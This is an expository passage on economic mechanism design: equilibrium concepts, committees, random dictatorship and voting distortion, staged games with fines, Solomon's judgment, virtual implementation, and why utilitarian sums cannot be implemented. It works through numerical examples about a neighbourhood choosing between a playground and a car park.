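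To finish, pick for each member one outcome that they prefer to their target. The picks cannot all be the same, or that outcome would be a *z*. Suppose they are *a* for Ana, *b* for Ben and *c* for Dan, and take a state in which all three rank these outcomes above everything else, as follows:

| Ana | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | *c* | *a* |
| *a* | *b* | *c* |

An efficient rule must list one of the three, say *a*. Ana and Dan prefer *b* to *a*, and Ben prefers *b* to his old target. If *a* becomes the new target for Ana and Dan, then everyone prefers *b* to their target, which is impossible. The same argument works if the rule lists *b* or *c*.

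Under Nash equilibrium, a planner with three members can treat a lone dissenter as the one who deviated. Under Berge equilibrium, the other two may have changed their messages together, so the planner can't tell who deviated, just as with only two members. Savva and colleagues also show that any rule that can be implemented in Berge equilibrium can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, but that the reverse is true only when there are two members.

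Savva and colleagues conclude that a planner can achieve more with selfish members than with altruistic ones, but this depends on a particular kind of altruism. In a Berge equilibrium, the others must be doing the best they can for Ana, for Ben and for Dan separately, and nobody weighs Ana's gain against Ben's loss. If all three wanted the largest total, they would agree on which option was best, and the group could put any of them in charge. Savva and colleagues cite 2012 work by Kucuksenel in which caring more about others tends to bring the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

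### Consulting only some members

A planner who does not want a dictator may also not want to read everyone's message. Saran and Tumennasan (2011), in *Whose Opinion Counts?*, study games in which everyone sends a message but only some messages count.

A fixed committee can implement fewer rules than the whole group. Suppose a fourth neighbour, Eve, does not care what the group builds, and the committee consists of Ben, Dan and Eve. None of their preferences depend on the strength of Ana's need, so the committee's game has the same equilibria in both states. With payments, the whole group could implement the surplus optimum, but only because Ana can object to a false report.

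Even a small chance that everybody's message counts can restore her influence. Saran and Tumennasan assume that at most *n* − 2 of the *n* members ever share a favourite outcome, as is usual when there is money to divide. If there is also such a chance, any three members can serve as the committee, and the planner can implement every rule that is implementable by asking everyone. Ana's objection will probably make no difference, but she loses nothing by making it and gains in the rare case where it counts.

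A planner can also count the messages of four members drawn at random, but three are not always enough. With four, any three members who disagree have some chance of being drawn together with any other member, and the proof uses this to rule out equilibria in which people disagree.

In both versions, members must send their messages before they know whose will count. If sampled members could learn who else was in the sample and then change their messages, the planner would face stricter conditions than with a fixed committee. The results also depend on the assumption about favourites. Saran and Tumennasan give an example with four members and two options in which the whole group can implement a rule, but no smaller committee can, even with an occasional vote of everyone.

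### What a single decider costs

A sample of one is a *random dictatorship*, in which a randomly drawn member decides for the group. In the playground example, the best possible totals are 4 in the mild state and 6 in the strong one. The last column gives the larger of two ratios, one for each state, of the best total divided by the expected total.

| Who decides | Mild | Strong | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
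| Ana | 3 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Ben, or a majority vote | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| A random member | 3.67 | 4.67 | 1.29 |
| A lottery: playground with probability 4/7 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 1.17 |

In each state, letting a random member decide gives the group less than the best fixed decider for that state, but its worst case is better than that of either fixed decider. The lottery in the last row has a better worst case still. Everyone's ranking is the same in both states, so a planner who sees only rankings must use the same probabilities in both. A probability of 4/7 makes both ratios 7/6, and any other probability makes one of them larger. To find this probability, the planner must know that Ana's number is either 3 or 6. If her number could be anything, and the planner gave the playground a probability below one, the ratio could come close to one divided by that probability.

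In voting research, a rule's *distortion* is its worst ratio over all the utilities that fit the rankings. Researchers have to restrict those utilities to get finite results.

A common assumption is that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose two voters rank two options in opposite orders. One has utilities of 1 and 0, and the other has utilities very close to 1/2 for each. The better option has a total of about 1.5, while a fair coin gives an expected total of about 1. Rankings don't show which voter cares more, so no rule based on rankings alone can guarantee a ratio of best total to expected total, called distortion, below 3/2. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives a rule that achieves 3/2 for any number of voters choosing between two options. With *m* options, the best possible distortion is between about half and twice the square root of *m*. The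 distortion of random dictatorship grows much faster, in proportion to *m* to the power 3/2, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026).

Each neighbour values one of the two options at 0, so under the assumption behind these figures they must value the other at 1, whether Ana's need is mild or strong. The car park therefore always wins by 2 to 1.

Another approach treats voters and options as points in space, and measures each voter's cost by the distance to the chosen option. Voters rank nearer options higher, and the aim is the smallest total distance. Random dictatorship does much better here. Let *o* be the best option and let *b* be the favourite of the voter *v* who decides. Since *b* is at least as close to *v* as *o* is, the distance between *b* and *o* is at most twice the distance *d*(*v*, *o*). For any other voter *u*,

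$$d(u,b) \le d(u,o) + d(o,b) \le d(u,o) + 2\,d(v,o).$$

The deciding voter does at least as well with *b* as with *o*. Averaging over all *n* possible deciders gives an expected cost of at most 3 − 2/*n* times the lowest possible cost.

No rule that avoids chance can guarantee that voters' total distance from the chosen option is less than three times the minimum. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) explains this with two options and an evenly split vote. Suppose the voters who prefer *A* are almost halfway between the options, and those who prefer *B* are exactly at *B*. Then the total distance to *A* is nearly three times the total distance to *B*. The rankings would look the same if the positions were reversed, so a rule that always picks one of the two may pick the wrong one. A coin toss gives an expected ratio of about 2.

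Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, report that the best known voting rule has a distortion of 2.1248 and that no rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.1126. They prove that a lottery over two well-chosen options can always achieve a distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only an extremely small improvement. No lottery over two options can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

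Choosing a decider at random has also helped in building better rules. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes the first rule, from 2024, to beat a distortion of 3 by a fixed amount. That rule sometimes picks a random voter's favourite from a restricted set of options, and otherwise draws the winner from a lottery based on how the options compare in pairs.

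All these bounds assume honest rankings. Voters have no reason to lie under random dictatorship, but the calculations behind the better bounds do not show whether voters would gain by misreporting.

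## 1988 to 1992: mechanisms with several stages

Many of these limits arise because Nash equilibrium assumes so little about people. For example, a unanimous vote for a playground can be an equilibrium even if Ben and Dan don't want the playground. In the 1980s, researchers began to narrow the predictions, some by ruling out threats that nobody would carry out and others by ruling out messages that nobody has a reason to send. This leaves far fewer bad equilibria, and a rule no longer has to be monotonic to be implemented.

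### A price that depends on the buyer's value

Suppose a seller has a good that is worth nothing to her and either 10 or 14 to a buyer. They agree that the price will be half the buyer's value, so 5 or 7. Both will know that value when they trade, but no court will know it.

This rule fails Maskin's condition. If the good's value to the buyer rises from 10 to 14, buying it at 5 becomes more attractive compared with any alternative that might leave the buyer without it, and no less attractive compared with the rest. The seller cares only about money, so her ranking stays the same. Trade at 5 has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but the rule now requires a price of 7. Any game that leads to a price of 5 when the good is worth 10 therefore also has an equilibrium with that price when it is worth 14.

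Moore and Repullo (1988) point out in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that the problem arises whenever people pay according to how much they want something. Suppose every household values a bridge at 1, and then one comes to value it at 100. If the bridge is worth building in both cases, a monotonic rule cannot raise that household's share of the cost.

Their solution is to let people move in turn. For the buyer and the seller, the game could go as follows:

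1. The buyer states a value. If he says 14, he buys the good at 7 and the game ends.
2. If he says 10, the seller either accepts this, and he buys at 5, or challenges him.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 10, and the seller must offer him the good at 12. If he accepts, she collects both the 12 and his fine. If he refuses, there is no sale, she pays a fine of 10 too, and both fines go to an outsider.

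| What happens | Worth 10: buyer | Worth 10: seller | Worth 14: buyer | Worth 14: seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer says 14 | 3 | 7 | **7** | **7** |
| Buyer says 10, no challenge | **5** | **5** | 9 | 5 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts | −12 | 22 | −8 | 22 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

We can predict the result by working backward from the last stage. Suppose the good is worth 14 to the buyer. Once challenged, he has already lost the fine, so he accepts the offer and ends up with −8 instead of −10. The seller knows this, so if the buyer says 10, she challenges and gets 22 instead of 5. The buyer knows that too, so he says 14 and gets 7.

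If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses to pay 12 for it. A challenge would cost the seller 10, so she accepts a statement of 10 and gets 5. The buyer therefore says 10, which gives him 5, rather than 14, which would give him 3. In both cases he tells the truth, the seller gets the intended price and nobody pays a fine.

This reasoning finds the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which every later choice is in the chooser's interest when the time comes, even choices the players never reach. When the good is worth 14, the game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer says 10 and plans to refuse any offer, and the seller doesn't challenge. Given his plan, a challenge would cost her 10, so she has no reason to change, and he is happy to buy at 5. Maskin's theorem guarantees that some such equilibrium exists. But this one depends on a threat that the buyer would not carry out,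 because once challenged he would do better to accept.

The offer of 12 separates an honest buyer from a liar because it falls between the two possible values. In this example the game would work even without the fines. A buyer who hid a value of 14 would pay 12 instead of 7, and a seller who challenged an honest buyer would lose a sale at 5. Fines become necessary if the agreed price equals the buyer's full value. If honesty meant paying 14, he would rather lie and buy at 12, unless the lie cost him more than 2 in fines.

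*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of the game for that case, taken from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and then chooses between buying the good for 6 and an even chance of getting it for nothing. If the good is worth 14 to him, buying gives him 8 and the even chance 7, so he buys. If it is worth 10, buying gives him 4 and the even chance 5, so he takes the chance. His choice therefore exposes a lie even though the price of 6 is below both values. The planner needs only a pair of outcomes that the buyer ranks differently in the two states.

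The prediction requires the seller to trust that a buyer who has just lied will then act sensibly. In the laboratory, people often fail to tell the truth in such games, as Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) found in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*.

### What a planner can do with stages and money

Moore and Repullo extend the scheme to any group whose members value money the same way whatever the outcome. Each member in turn states their preferences, and another member may challenge the statement by giving a different version of those preferences. A challenged member pays a large fine and chooses between two outcomes. The planner picks the pair so that someone with the stated preferences would choose one and someone with the challenger's version would choose the other. If the member chooses the outcome that fits the challenger's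 version, the challenger receives the fine. Otherwise the challenger pays a fine as well. If no one challenges, the planner applies the rule to the stated preferences.

The rule can be almost any function of the members' preferences. It need not be efficient or monotonic, and it can call for any division of the money. The main restriction is that valuations and payments must be bounded, so that the planner can set a fine larger than anything a member could gain from lying.

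The neighbours can therefore divide their gain equally even when the playground could be worth 3, 6 or 9 to Ana. No game can achieve this in Nash equilibrium. Ana should pay 5⅓ if the playground is worth 6 to her and 7⅓ if it is worth 9. She states her value, and Ben may then challenge her.

If Ana says the playground is worth 6 to her when it is worth 9, Ben challenges her. Ana pays a fine of 10 and chooses between the playground at a price of 7.50 and the car park for free. She takes the playground, which shows that Ben was right, and ends up with 9 − 7.50 − 10 = −8.50 instead of the 1⅔ she would have had by telling the truth. If Ben challenges her when 6 is the true value, she takes the car park and Ben pays a fine of 10. Ben can check a statement of 3 in the same way with a price of 4.50.

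Ben is the only other person who needs to know how much the playground is worth to Ana. Moore and Repullo show that, in general, each member's preferences need to be known to just one other member, so a group can use the scheme even if no one knows everyone's preferences. A third member also allows the fines to stay in the group. If Ben and Ana both have to pay, Dan can keep the money, whereas with only two people it has to leave the group. They never both have to pay in equilibrium, but two people about to lose the money would have a reason to renegotiate.

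Maskin and Sjostrom describe a shorter scheme for two people. Both report the whole state at the same time, and the planner applies the rule if they agree. If they disagree, one of them pays a fine and faces a test, a choice between two outcomes that shows who was right. The other receives a bonus or pays a fine, depending on that choice. They cannot disagree in equilibrium, because at least one of them could avoid a fine by agreeing. They also cannot agree on a lie, because the person who does not face the test could tell the truth and collect the bonus.

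Without the assumption about money, the general condition is a weaker form of monotonicity. Someone's ranking still has to change, but the change need not involve the outcome *a* that the planner wants to drop. It can be between two other outcomes, provided that a chain of choices connects them to *a*. Suppose *a* is best in state θ but not in θ′. There must be outcomes $a_0 = a, a_1, \dots, a_{\ell+1}$ and members $j(0), \dots, j(\ell)$ such that

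$$u_{j(k)}(a_k,\theta) \ge u_{j(k)}(a_{k+1},\theta) \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,\ell,$$

$$u_{j(\ell)}(a_\ell,\theta') < u_{j(\ell)}(a_{\ell+1},\theta').$$

In the buyer's case, $a_0$ is trade at 5, $a_1$ is no sale with both paying fines, and $a_2$ is a sale at 12 with the buyer paying a fine. When the good is worth 10, the seller prefers $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the buyer prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, so neither moves along the chain. When the good is worth 14, the buyer prefers $a_2$ to $a_1$, which gives the seller a reason to challenge. If the chain has only one link, the condition reduces to Maskin's.

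Abreu and Sen showed in 1990 that a slightly stronger version of this condition is necessary, and that with three or more members and no veto power it is also sufficient. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, closed the remaining gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for groups of three or more.

Moore and Repullo give an example in which the change of ranking is hard to find. Two people share the uncertain returns of a project and agree that whoever does better will compensate the other. Both always want more money, so their rankings of fixed payments never change. But if people become more willing to take risks as they get richer, a person whose return was high will accept some gambles that a person with a low return would refuse. A rule that sets a fixed payment for each return is not monotonic, because a person whose return falls becomes more cautious and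 likes the fixed payment better relative to any gamble. In a game with stages, the planner can use a gamble to test whether a person's return was high or low.

Stages help less when there is no money. Palfrey reports that many voting rules still cannot be implemented, including most runoff elections and points systems such as Borda's. Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, can be. The games in Moore and Repullo's general proof are also much less natural than the scheme with fines. Members move simultaneously at every stage, and disagreements can lead to the integer games that Jackson criticised. Moore and Repullo say they present these games to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

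### King Solomon's judgment

Two women come before King Solomon, each claiming to be a baby's mother. Both women know who the mother is, but he doesn't. He proposes to cut the child in two, and when one woman gives up her claim so that the child will live, he awards her the child. Solomon could not rely on this trick again, since an impostor who had heard the story would give up her claim too.

Two women, Ruth and Miriam, each claim to be a child's mother. The true mother would rather see the child go to the other woman than die, while the impostor would rather see it die.

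| | Ruth | Miriam |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is the mother | Ruth, Miriam, death | Miriam, death, Ruth |
| Miriam is the mother | Ruth, death, Miriam | Miriam, Ruth, death |

Each cell lists who gets the child, from best to worst. The rule "give the child to its mother" is not monotonic. If Ruth is the mother, the rule gives her the child. If Miriam is the mother instead, "Ruth gets the child" stays at the top of Ruth's ranking and moves up in Miriam's, so a monotonic rule would still have to give Ruth the child.

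Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient Allocation of a "Prize"*, treat the dilemma as the problem of giving a prize to whoever values it most. Suppose the child is worth 10 to its mother and 4 to the impostor, and that both women can pay. Solomon asks Ruth whether the child is hers. If she says no, Miriam gets the child. If she says yes, he asks Miriam whether she objects. If Miriam does not object, Ruth gets the child. If Miriam objects, she gets the child but pays 7, and Ruth pays a fine of 1.

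If Ruth is the mother, objecting would give Miriam 4 − 7 = −3, so she stays silent and Ruth gets the child for nothing. If Miriam is the mother, objecting would give her 10 − 7 = 3, so she would object if Ruth claimed the child. Ruth would then pay a fine of 1 and get nothing, so she says no, and Miriam gets the child for nothing. Without this small fine, Ruth would lose nothing by making a false claim, and Miriam might have to pay 7 for her own child.

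Solomon doesn't need to know either value exactly, as long as 7 is between them. But with more than two claimants, the same game can have inefficient equilibria and needs some changes.

Payments also make the rule monotonic, because giving the child to the woman who values it more is then the surplus optimum. The advantage of taking turns is simplicity, since each woman answers at most one question and working out the right answer takes only two steps.

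### Messages that nobody has a reason to send

Another way to remove bad equilibria is to keep moves simultaneous but assume that people don't send weakly dominated messages. A message is *weakly dominated* if the sender has another that is never worse, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Ben's vote for the playground is an example, since switching to the car park can only help him. A Nash equilibrium in which nobody sends a weakly dominated message is an *undominated Nash equilibrium*.

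Monotonicity is no longer necessary under this standard. When the outcome of a Nash equilibrium rises in someone's ranking, it remains a Nash equilibrium outcome, but that person's message may now be dominated, as Maskin and Sjostrom explain.

Matthew Jackson, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava published a simple mechanism of this kind in 1994. In a version for the buyer and the seller, the buyer reports a value of 10 or 14. At the same time, the seller either reports the buyer's value or asks for a test.

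- If she reports a value, the buyer gets the good at half that value, whatever he reported. She pays a fine of 10 if their reports differ.
- If she asks for a test, she pays a fine of 10. The buyer gets the good at 12 if he reported 14, and nothing if he reported 10.

The buyer's report affects his own payoff only if there is a test. In a test, he gains 2 by reporting 14 if the good is worth 14 to him, and avoids a loss of 2 by reporting 10 if it is worth 10, so a false report is dominated. The seller should never ask for a test, because it gives her 2 if the buyer reports 14 and −10 if he reports 10, while reporting 14 would give her 7 and −3 in the same two cases. If she expects an honest report from the buyer, she does best to match it, so the price is right in both states.

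When the good is worth 14, both reporting 10 is also a Nash equilibrium. The buyer then gets the good at 5, and the seller would lose by reporting anything else. The only objection to this equilibrium is that the buyer's report is dominated, and it is dominated only because of a test that the seller has no reason to ask for. Maskin and Sjostrom call this the most disturbing feature of the mechanism. The buyer also prefers the bad equilibrium, which gives him 9 instead of 7, and he loses nothing by lying if he can convince the seller that he will report 10.

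Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, prove that with three or more members, none of whom is ever indifferent between all outcomes, a game can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power. These rules include plurality rule, which is not monotonic.

Their proof, however, uses infinite sets of messages. To remove a bad equilibrium, they add a message that is slightly better than the one the equilibrium relies on. This may create another bad equilibrium, so they add a still better message, and so on without end. Every message in the chain is dominated by the next, so none of them counts, and a player has no best message to choose. Palfrey himself later wrote that few would argue that such mechanisms solve the problem satisfactorily. Jackson proposed in 1992 that a mechanism should be *bounded*, meaning that every dominated message is dominated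 by an undominated one. The game with the test is bounded, and similar games work for most problems that involve money or goods.

Moore and Repullo accept that undominated Nash equilibrium covers more rules than their own approach, especially in voting. But they doubt that people always avoid dominated messages, particularly if everyone would be better off in the bad equilibrium. They find it easier to believe that people who move in turn will work out what happens next.

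### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

A planner can also accept an approximate result instead of predicting play more sharply. A rule is *virtually implementable* if, for any margin of error, however small, some game's equilibrium outcomes are within that margin of what the rule prescribes in every state. The outcomes are lotteries, so there is a small chance of getting something else. Hitoshi Matsushima introduced the idea in 1988. *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Abreu and Sen, 1991) showed that every rule is virtually implementable when there are three or more members and preferences meet mild conditions.

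The example of the buyer and seller shows why a small chance of error makes so much difference. Trade at 5 violates monotonicity because the buyer already gets the good for certain, so the planner cannot offer him more of it at a higher price. If the planner delivers the good with only 99 per cent probability, he can make a better offer of certain delivery at a price of 5.12.

| | Worth 10 | Worth 14 |
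|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent chance of the good, price 5 | **4.90** | 8.86 |
| Certain delivery, price 5.12 | 4.88 | **8.88** |

The last 1 per cent of the buyer's chance of getting the good is worth 0.10 to him if the good is worth 10 and 0.14 if it is worth 14, so he would pay 0.12 for it only in the second case. When the value rises from 10 to 14, a 99 per cent chance at a price of 5 therefore falls in his ranking, and the planner may replace it with a 99 per cent chance at 7. The opposite change also works, because when the value falls from 14 to 10, the buyer becomes willing to give up 1 per cent of his chance to save 0.12. The amended rule is monotonic, and the pair loses 1 per cent of the good's value on average.

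The same argument works for almost any rule. Suppose there are finitely many options and people judge a lottery by its average utility. With three options, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and a person's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. If that person's preferences over lotteries change, the slope of all the lines changes, so the old and new lines through any point inside the triangle cross. Near every such point there are therefore lotteries that the person used to like less than that point and now likes more. Because every lottery inside the triangle has fallen relative to some of its neighbors, the planner may drop it.

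A rule that picks outcomes with certainty can fail to be monotonic because, at a corner of the triangle, the crossing may fall outside it, where there are no lotteries. The planner can avoid the corners by giving every option at least a tiny probability. This also satisfies no veto power, because nobody has a favourite among such lotteries when a little more probability can always be moved to the option they like best. Maskin's theorem then applies, so a game exists for every ordinal rule if there are three or more members and none of them is indifferent between all the options. Sen and Abreu also give a separate condition for two people.

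### Many small decisions

A planner who relies on Maskin's theorem still needs a game with a contest of numbers. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, avoid this with a mechanism that has finitely many messages and only requires people to reason in steps. They first rule out messages that do worse than some other message whatever everyone else does, then messages that do worse once those are gone, and so on.

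The central idea is to split a decision into many small ones, so that a small fine outweighs any gain from lying about one of them. In a simplified version for the neighbours, Ana first says whether her need is mild or strong. Each neighbour then writes a list of 1,000 statements about Ana's need. With probability 1 per cent, the planner uses Ana's first answer and gives her the playground at a price of 4.50 if she said "strong", or the car park if she said "mild". Otherwise the planner draws a number from 1 to 1,000 and builds whatever would be right if the majority of the statements with that number were true. The person whose list contradicts Ana's first answer at the lowest number pays a fine of 0.01, and if several people tie, each of them pays it.

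Ana's first answer is honest because, with the 1 per cent chance, a lie would lose her 0.015 on average, more than the fine. If Ben lies in the first statement on his list and someone else also lies there, he gains at most 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002 and pays a fine that he could have avoided by telling the truth. If nobody else lies there, his lie cannot change the majority, and he still pays. Ana could gain as much as 6 from a change of outcome, but one statement is worth at most 0.006 to her, which is also less than the fine. So nobody lies in the first statement.

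Once everyone knows this, the same argument applies to the second statement, then the third, and so on to the last. The neighbours get the right option in both states, but when Ana's need is strong, there is a 1 per cent chance that she also has to pay 4.50.

Very small fines are enough, but here each neighbour has to trust the others to reason through about a thousand steps. The planner could shorten the lists by raising the fine and the probability of using Ana's first answer. A list of 100 statements would need a fine of more than 0.06, and the probability would have to be above 4 per cent to keep Ana honest.

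Abreu and Matsushima (1994) later adapted the technique in *Exact Implementation*, showing that with arbitrarily small fines and three or more members, a planner can get exactly the right outcome if people rule out weakly dominated messages step by step. Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, turn the 1992 mechanism into a finite game in which people move in turn. Jain and Lombardi (2023), in their own *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, extend finite mechanisms to rules that list several outcomes as best, for groups of more than three and under a restriction on preferences.

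Virtual implementation also has weaknesses. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues repeat Jackson's objection that it breaks down if people do not value lotteries exactly at their averages. A risk-averse buyer in the example might pay 0.12 for certainty even when the good is worth 10 to him, and the planner would then mistake his value for 14. They also note that the planner must be willing to carry out an outcome that everyone knows is inefficient. One time in a hundred, the seller has to keep a good that is worth nothing to her, even though the buyer wants it and would pay for it.

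The planner also can't learn every kind of intensity from lotteries. Suppose the neighbours have no money and can choose between the playground, the garden and the car park. These are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Ana if her need is mild, and 6, 2 and 0 if it is strong. Offered the garden or an even chance of the playground or the car park, she takes the garden if her need is mild (2 against 1.5) and the gamble if it is strong (3 against 2). The planner learns how much she wants the playground compared with the garden, but not how her feelings compare with Ben's. If the playground and the car park are the only options, she always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the playground, so the planner learns nothing about how strong her need is.

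## The 1990s: why no mechanism implements the utilitarian sum

Suppose that the playground numbers are utilities and that the neighbours have no money to exchange. They can build the playground, build the car park or draw lots between the two. If they build the playground with probability *q*, Ana's expected utility is 3*q* when her need is mild and 6*q* when it is strong, while Ben and Dan each expect 2(1 − *q*) in both states. Ana always wants *q* as large as possible, and the other two always want it as small as possible. Each neighbour therefore ranks all the outcomes, including lotteries, the same way in both states, so any game the planner designs has the same equilibria in both. But the utilitarian optimum is the car park in the mild state and the playground in the strong one.

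### The proof

The argument works for any group. Take two states θ and θ′ that differ only in the scales of the members' utilities:

$$u_i(a,\theta') = \alpha_i\,u_i(a,\theta) + \beta_i, \qquad \alpha_i > 0.$$

In the example, α is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben and Dan, and every β is 0. Write $U_i(p,\theta)$ for member *i*'s expected utility from a lottery *p*. For any two lotteries *p* and *r*,

$$U_i(p,\theta') - U_i(r,\theta') = \alpha_i\,\bigl[U_i(p,\theta) - U_i(r,\theta)\bigr].$$

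Since α is positive, both differences have the same sign, so member *i* prefers *p* to *r* in one state exactly when *i* does in the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of messages that passes a list of such comparisons, one for each member and each message that member could switch to. Subgame-perfect equilibrium makes the comparisons at every stage of a game, and mixed strategies only turn the outcomes into lotteries. To rule out dominated messages, or to find the correlated equilibria or the rationalizable messages, we again only need to know which of two lotteries a member prefers. For all these concepts, the set of equilibria *E* is therefore the same in θ and θ′. If a mechanism with outcome function *g* implements a rule *F*, then

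$$F(\theta) = g(E(\theta)) = g(E(\theta')) = F(\theta').$$

The utilitarian rule picks different options in the mild and strong states, so no mechanism implements it.

Learning doesn't help either. Under regret matching, players choose each message with a probability proportional to its regret. Doubling Ana's utilities doubles all her regrets, so the probabilities don't change.

Virtual implementation, which allows a small chance of the wrong outcome, fails for the same reason. If an equilibrium gives the playground with probability *q* in one state, it gives it with the same probability in the other. But the planner needs *q* to be near 0 when Ana's need is mild and near 1 when it is strong.

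Baliga and Sjöström state the limit as *preference reversal*, the requirement that if a rule picks different outcomes in two states, some member must rank some pair of outcomes, or of lotteries, differently in those states. Maskin and Sjöström add that with three or more members and a suitable equilibrium concept, a planner needs little more than this to implement a rule. The results of the late 1980s and early 1990s therefore covered most ordinal rules, but not the utilitarian rule or most egalitarian ones.

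The proof assumes that the players care only about outcomes and that the states differ only in the scale of the players' preferences. A planner can avoid the result only by changing the rule or finding another difference between the states.

### Money measures willingness to pay

If the neighbours have money and an extra unit is always worth the same to Ana, she will pay more for the playground when her need is strong. That is enough to implement the surplus optimum. But what people will pay also depends on how much they need the money for other things. Suppose that Ana is poor, that Ben and Dan are rich, and that Ana's need is strong:

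| | Ana | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred option | Playground | Car park | Car park |
| Utility gained from it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility of one unit of money | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most they would pay for it | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ben alone would outbid Ana, 4 to 3, although she would gain three times as much as he would. The car park is the surplus optimum, by 8 to 3, but the playground is the utilitarian optimum of the two options, by 6 to 4. Under the Clarke tax, the group would build the car park and nobody would pay a tax, because the car park would win even without Ben or Dan's vote.

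One defence of the surplus optimum is that the winners could compensate Ana. If Ben and Dan each pay her 1.75, she gets 3.5 units of money, worth 7 to her, and they are each left with 2 − 0.875 = 1.125. All three prefer the car park with these payments to the playground without any. If the planner can make the payments part of the rule, the car park is the better choice. Without the payments, Ana loses 6 so that Ben and Dan can gain 4 between them.

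A planner who knew the table could also correct for wealth by multiplying Ana's valuation by 2 and the others' by 0.5, which gives totals of 6 for the playground and 4 for the car park. Fixed weights do not violate monotonicity, but the planner must get them from outside the game.

Ana's circumstances may also change how much she values money. Suppose that in the mild state the playground is worth 3 to her and a unit of money is worth 1, while in the strong state they are worth 6 and 2. She would pay at most 3 in both states. Her utilities have again changed only in scale, so the proof applies even though the neighbours can make payments. The most she would pay measures how much she wants the playground relative to money, but not how her gain compares with Ben's.

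### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for choosing the largest sum. In one, people judge from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. When Ana's need is strong, a person with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Dan expects a utility of (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2 from the playground and (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3 from the car park. Such a person would choose the option with the highest average utility, which for a fixed group is the one with the largest sum.

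His other argument is a theorem from 1955. Suppose that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group's own ranking of lotteries also has this form, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. Then there is a utility function for the group of the form

$$W(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a) + c,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative. This is a strong result from mild assumptions, but it leaves the weights open. If we double Ana's utilities and halve her weight, *W* stays the same. With a weight of 1 for everyone, the group builds the playground in the strong state. If Ana's weight is 0.5, her 6 counts as 3 and the car park wins. Both choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

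The argument from the veil fixes the weights, but only because it assumes that people can compare one person's gains with another's. Someone behind the veil must be able to judge whether it is better to be Ana with a playground or Ben with a car park. Economists call such judgements *extended preferences*, because they cover who one is as well as what one gets. Harsanyi assumed that everyone behind the veil would have the same extended preferences, and according to *Fair Utilitarianism*, this assumption has attracted much criticism. Ben and Dan may each imagine being Ana and disagree about how much the playground would matter.

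Even agreement about the comparison would not help the planner. Ana, Ben and Dan may all accept that 6 is more than 2 + 2 and that the group ought to build the playground, but if each still acts on their own preferences, the game has the same equilibria as before.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

One response is to choose the weights by a formula. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale each member's utilities so that the member's worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and then add them up:

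$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \min_b u_i(b)}{\max_b u_i(b) - \min_b u_i(b)}.$$

Any change of scale cancels out, so the rescaled numbers depend only on how the member ranks lotteries. The rule is therefore ordinal, and a planner can implement it virtually when there are three or more members.

Dhillon and Mertens started from the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two. They weakened this condition, mainly by letting the strength of preferences count, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the resulting conditions. They explain at the start of the paper that we can say one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x* only if we know how both of them compare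 *x* and *y* with other options.

Several economists have since derived the rule from other conditions. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. It applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent between them.

The playground example has no other options, so the rescaled numbers are the same in both states and the car park always wins by 2 to 1.

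A third option provides more information, but the rule may use it in a surprising way. Suppose the neighbours could also plant a garden, worth 2 to Ana in both states and 1.5 to each of the others. The totals are below, with the winner in bold.

| | Mild: utilities | Strong: utilities | Mild: rescaled | Strong: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 3 | **6** | 1 | 1 |
| Garden | **5** | 5 | **2.17** | 1.83 |
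| Car park | 4 | 4 | 2 | **2** |

When Ana's need becomes strong, the utilitarian rule switches from the garden to the playground. Relative utilitarianism switches from the garden to the car park, the option Ana likes least. The stronger need raises the top of her scale, so the garden falls from 2/3 to 1/3 on that scale, while the playground stays at 1.

The choice also depends on which options are available. If a rubbish tip worth −6 to Ben and to Dan and 0 to Ana replaces the garden, Ben's and Dan's scales run from −6 to 2, so the playground counts as 0.75 for each of them instead of 0. The playground then beats the car park by 2.5 to 2 in both states, although nobody wants the tip and the rule would never choose it. If Ana can add options, she can get her playground by suggesting something the others would hate.

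### Letting the planner play

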